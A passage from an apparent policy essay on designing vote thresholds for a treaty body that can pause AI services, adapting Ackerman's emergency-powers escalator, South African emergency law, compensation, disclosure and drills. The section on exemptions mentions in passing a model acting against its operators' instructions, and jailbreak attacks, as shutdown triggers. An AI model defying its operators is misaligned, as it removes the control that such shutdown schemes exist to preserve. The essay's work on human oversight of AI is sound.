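### Why longer and broader orders need more votes

F, the cost of a false shutdown, grows with the length of the order. At the earlier rough figure of $100 million a day for a service with 100 million users, a mistaken 72-hour pause costs $300 million and a mistaken two-week stop costs $1.4 billion. With the error rates of the nine-member example, the formula gives a threshold of 4 of 9 for the pause and 5 of 9 for the two-week stop if M, the net harm a shutdown would prevent, is between about $13 billion and $62 billion.

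The best threshold also depends on how many services stop. Users of one stopped service can turn to a rival, but not if five leading services stop at once. If that raised the cost to $10 per user per day, stopping all five for two weeks would cost $70 billion, and the best threshold for the same emergencies would be 6 of 9.

The treaty should define an order's breadth by its effect, because the wording can mislead, as it did in June. An order to disconnect a data centre that several providers share should count as an order against all of them.

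A successful first vote is a reason not to raise the threshold for the extension, because it is evidence of a real emergency. Under 4 of 9, it raises the probability of one from 1% to about 55%. If the danger always outlasted the pause and members voted again on fresh evidence, 4 of 9 would be enough for the extension even if M were no larger than F. A higher threshold makes sense if the pause usually gives the provider time to repair the fault. If nine in ten faults were fixed within 72 hours, the probability of a continuing emergency would fall to about 5%, and 5 of 9 would be best for any M from a fifth of F to nearly eight times F.

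### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman (2004), a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" for the aftermath of a terrorist attack, when a government may want to detain people without the usual evidence. The powers would lapse at the end of each period unless legislators voted to renew them, and each renewal would require a larger majority than the last.

| Period | Votes in the legislature | Equivalent in a body of nine |
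|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | none, the executive acts alone | none |
| Next two or three months | majority | 5 |
| Next two months | 60% | 6 |
| Next two months | 70% | 7 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 8 |

Ackerman expected the escalator to affect behaviour even before a vote failed. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who fear looking soft can vote yes at first, when the measure would pass anyway, and point to that vote later if they refuse an extension.

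A shutdown body could work similarly. If four governments ordered a pause on Friday and needed a fifth vote by Monday to extend it, they would have a reason to collect evidence and keep the order narrow. An ally of the host state could support three days as a precaution without committing to three weeks.

### South Africa's version, and the way round it

South Africa's constitution is the first that Ackerman could find that requires a larger majority for later extensions of a state of emergency. Under section 37, as reproduced by Acts Online, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and later ones need 60%. In a body of nine, those thresholds would be five votes and six.

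Ackerman thought the second step was too low. The African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely on its own. A bloc of six allied governments could do the same in a shutdown body.

The pandemic exposed a bigger weakness, which is that the government could bypass section 37 by using another law. South Africa appears never to have used section 37, and *Riots in SA*, a briefing by the law firm Webber Wentzel, notes that there are no regulations under the accompanying statute. In March 2020 the government instead used the Disaster Management Act, which lets a minister declare a state of disaster for three months and then extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice. Under that act it confined people to their homes, closed schools and restricted alcohol sales. The state of disaster lasted until April 2022, and the Assembly never had to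 vote on an extension.

In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026), the Democratic Alliance, then an opposition party, argued before South Africa's Constitutional Court that a state of disaster was a state of emergency without the safeguards. Six of the nine judges disagreed. They held that an emergency lets the state set aside parts of the Bill of Rights, whereas in a disaster the courts can still strike down any restriction that the state cannot justify. The other three would have given the National Assembly the power to reject the minister's regulations.

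Whatever the merits in South African law, a government that has an easier route will take it. Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, accepted that his scheme would be pointless unless lawmakers also cut back other laws that gave the president more power. The equivalent laws for a shutdown treaty include the export rules behind the June order. Few governments would give up such powers entirely, but they might agree to put any national order with worldwide effect to a members' vote within 72 hours.

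### Objections to the escalator

Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected that emergency powers differ too much to share one timetable. A country might tolerate soldiers on its streets for a few days and other measures for months. Ackerman replied that legislators should still vote on the whole package at once, even if that wasted some money, because the public could not tell who was responsible for a dozen separate votes. A shutdown treaty can combine these views by setting different thresholds for narrow and broad orders but holding a single vote on each order.

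Cole also asked what would happen if the emergency went on. Under an 80% rule, 21% of legislators could end powers that the other 79% still thought necessary, and the minority might be in denial about the danger. Ackerman answered that governments after a terrorist attack are more likely to become too strong in the long run than to be too weak in the short run. He also thought 80% could be reached if the attacks continued. His answer is less convincing for AI, because a dangerous model does not become safer with time unless someone repairs it. With a threshold of eight, two governments could put it back into service by refusing to extend the pause.

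Cole's third point was that legislatures rarely restrain a president in a crisis. Since 1976, American law has required Congress to review each declared emergency every six months, and by 2004 it had never done so. Ackerman replied that an emergency continues under that law if Congress does nothing, whereas under his proposal it would end, so the president would have to ask for a vote.

*The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) warns that officials would use emergency powers too often. After an attack that killed a dozen people, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it was not an emergency, and after several false alarms the public would stop taking declarations seriously. Ackerman had raised this danger himself, but argued that every use of the power angers constituents, whom legislators must face before the next vote. That check is weaker in a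 multinational body, where the angry users may live in countries that voted no.

Vermeule (2006) argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. If politicians in a panic cannot resist repressive laws, it is hard to see why they would adopt or respect a law that restrains them. Ackerman, however, wanted lawmakers to pass the law during a calm period. A treaty has some advantage because no single government can rewrite it in a panic, although any government can break it.

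### A complete rule for nine members

The rule below is an illustration to test, and its numbers are not a recommendation.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Pause one service for up to 72 hours | 4 of 9 |
| Extend that pause by up to two weeks | 5 of 9 |
| Keep the service stopped for longer, up to two months at a time | 6 of 9 |
| Stop services from several providers, for any length of time | 6 of 9 |
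| Restart | none, because the order lapses |

Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the rule would allow anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown. When an order lapses, the provider may restart the service but does not have to.

The evidence required could rise along with the number of votes. Ackerman would allow an emergency only after an actual attack, because security services always report serious threats and mark the reports secret. That is too strict for a first pause, which may be most useful before any damage is done. But an extension could require the technical panel to confirm an incident, or at least a fault that the provider has not repaired.

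The next table gives the chance that an order passes in three difficult cases. It treats each row as a separate vote and uses the usual error rates for honest members.

| Votes needed | False alarm, two captured members vote yes | Real emergency, two members unreachable and two hostile | Real emergency, host state votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 15% | 74% | 99% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.6% | 33% | 94% |
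| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 0% | 80% |

In a false alarm, the two captured members need only two of the seven honest members to vote for a pause by mistake, and a third to extend it. If the honest members do not change their minds over the first three days, about one false pause in six continues. The service loses an average of 0.8 days per false alarm. It would lose 2.5 days if four votes could stop it for the whole 17 days, and 0.4 days if the body required five votes from the start. Staging therefore makes a low threshold much less harmful, though a flat 5-of-9 rule still loses less time in this case.

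When two of the nine members are missing and two are hostile, five are left, and four of them must vote yes. If all five agree and have delegates on call who reply within half an hour on average, the fourth yes arrives after about 39 minutes. A flat 5-of-9 rule would need all five votes and would miss two emergencies in three. The pause also gives the missing members three days to return. If both do and nobody else changes their vote, 98% of these pauses are extended, compared with 44% if they stay away. The third stage is harder to pass. Even with both members back, six of the seven non-hostile members must agree, which happens in only 58% of emergencies.

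When an order targets the host state's own provider, the host's no vote alone makes little difference. If the host can also rely on two dependent governments, the chances fall to 90%, 66% and 26%, so a long stop becomes unlikely. Enforcement is a harder problem, because an order that four of nine governments support has the weakest authority of any in the rule, and the host may ask why it should obey when a majority did not vote for it. The best answer is that the order ends within three days and that refusing it would publicly breach the treaty.

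### Repeated pauses

Someone could harass a provider through repeated first pauses, without ever winning an extension. If two captured members raised a new false alarm every week, and the honest members judged each one independently, the service would be paused about eight times a year and spend 23 days offline. Four hostile governments could keep it offline permanently by voting for a new 72-hour pause whenever the last one expired.

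Ackerman dealt with a similar problem in a footnote. After an emergency lapses, the majority needed to declare a new one falls step by step, on the same timetable as it rose. The same schedule would be too weak for the nine-member rule, because the threshold would return to four votes after 72 hours and four governments could keep the service offline half the time. If a second pause against the same provider needed five votes for the next 60 days, four governments could stop it for at most three days in every 63. The rule has to count pauses by provider, because otherwise four governments could pause each of its services in turn.

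If a second, real emergency came within the 60 days, with two members unreachable and two hostile, the raised threshold would make the body miss it 67% of the time instead of 26%. A captor who wanted to protect a dangerous service could arrange a harmless pause in advance to raise the threshold. The treaty could therefore restore the 4-of-9 threshold as soon as the technical panel confirmed a new incident.

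### A restart that comes too early

If a shutdown order lapses unless members extend it, a faulty service can come back online because too few members responded. The alternative is to keep the service off until members vote to restart it. The table compares the two defaults when five votes are needed to extend the shutdown or to restart the service, two members are captured and two others are unreachable.

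| Situation | Order lapses unless five vote to extend it | Service stays off until five vote to restart it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is over, but the captured members want the service off | stays off 0.9% of the time | stays off 41% of the time |
| The danger continues, but the captured members want the service on | restarts 67% of the time | restarts 6% of the time |

Constitutions differ on whether an emergency continues or ends by default. Ackerman notes that Germany's allows its highest level of emergency, the state of defence, to continue until both houses of parliament vote to end it. Poland's ends an emergency after 90 days, with one possible extension of 60 days. He criticises the Polish limit because it applies even if the danger remains, and the government may then break the law.

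The nine-member rule lets the pause lapse because the provider can still decline to restart the service, and the host government can still use its own laws to keep it off. Neither helps if both want the service running, which is the case the treaty most needs to cover. One fix would be a single automatic 72-hour extension if the panel reports that the fault remains, while the secretariat looks for the missing members. A hostile minority could not use the extension without the panel's help.

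A restart can also be gradual, as it was in June. A shutdown body could let a service return to a few closely watched users before the order ends, so that any remaining fault would do less damage.

### Hospitals and other critical users

Mythos 5 returned first to a list of approved organisations, so a provider can sometimes keep a service running for named users only. A treaty could exempt hospitals, emergency services and power grid operators in this way. They would have to register in advance, since nobody can check thousands of applications during an emergency.

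Whether an exemption is safe depends on the incident. If strangers are using a jailbreak to attack computer systems, exempting a hospital with verified staff adds little risk. If the model is acting against its operators' instructions, every copy left running is a danger, including the hospital's. Registered accounts would also attract thieves. The order should therefore state whether exemptions apply, and critical users should have an older model or a manual procedure ready in case exemptions are not allowed.

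Ackerman also wanted to exempt some things from emergency powers altogether, including political expression. A shutdown treaty needs a similar exclusion. Without one, four governments could pause a chatbot for three days before an election because they disliked its answers about them.

### Who pays for a mistake

Ackerman would compensate every innocent person whom the state detained in an emergency. He compared them to landowners in the path of a new road, who receive payment because they give up land for everyone else's benefit. By the same reasoning, users and providers should receive some compensation for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, even if the members acted in good faith.

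By the earlier rough estimate, a false 72-hour pause would cost $300 million. If only the four governments that voted yes had to pay, each would owe $75 million. That would discourage harassment, but it would also discourage yes votes in real emergencies, because each of those governments would pay a quarter of the cost of a mistaken pause, while all nine would share the benefit of a justified one. If all nine contributed equally to a fund, each would pay about $33 million. The treaty could still require a member to pay the full amount if a later review found that it had acted in bad faith.

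A provider whose carelessness caused the emergency should not profit from the fund. Ackerman would similarly have made detainees return their compensation if a court later convicted them. Cole pointed out that prosecutors might then look for any minor offence to save the state money, and Ackerman agreed to limit the rule to terrorism offences. A shutdown fund should withhold payment only for faults that contributed to the incident. Otherwise lawyers could search the provider's records for an unrelated breach to avoid paying.

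### Publishing reasons and reviewing the order

The escalator gives governments a new motive for secrecy, because members that need a fifth and then a sixth vote may hide information that would lead others to vote no. Ackerman proposed giving the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each renewal, in secret if necessary, and decide how much the public could know. The body of nine could give that role to members that voted no.

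Ackerman observed that many secrets lose their value within about a week, which supports disclosure in stages. When the body orders a pause, it could publish the name of the service, the type of incident and the end date. Before voting on an extension, it could add a summary of the evidence, since the provider may have closed the security hole by then. Ethiopia's constitution similarly requires an inquiry board to publish, within one month, the names of everyone arrested under a state of emergency and the reasons for their arrest.

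Ackerman would also require a public inquest, chaired by a member of the opposition, within a year of the emergency's end. A year is too long after a 72-hour pause, since the 60-day restriction on new pauses would have ended and the same members might have voted again several times. A review within 60 days would be more useful. It should also cover failed votes, because otherwise the record would include every false shutdown but no missed emergencies.

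### Drills and reply times

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months as a drill. It compares this to the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which still carries a test message every hour. The IAEA also runs exercises for nuclear accidents, including checks that national contact points answer and full-scale rehearsals every few years.

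A test message shows that a line works, but it is little evidence that an official with authority to vote will answer at 3 a.m. A five-minute stop shows whether companies can carry out an order and whether hospitals have a working fallback. It would cost about $350,000 for each service with 100 million users, based on the earlier rough figure. Neither exercise would show how long nine governments take to reach a decision.

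To estimate how reliably each member would respond, the secretariat would need to run drills with realistic cases at unannounced times, including nights and holidays, and record when each member received the message, reached an authorised official and signed. A member that passed 12 monthly drills in a row might still miss one call in five. To be 95% confident that a member misses fewer than one in 20, the secretariat would need 59 drills in a row without a failure, which would take a little over a year of weekly drills.

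The results would replace the six-hour average assumed in the earlier examples, and could reveal an unworkable threshold before an emergency. Members should see one another's reply times, but the secretariat should not publish them, because an attacker would learn which governments are slowest to answer and at what hours.
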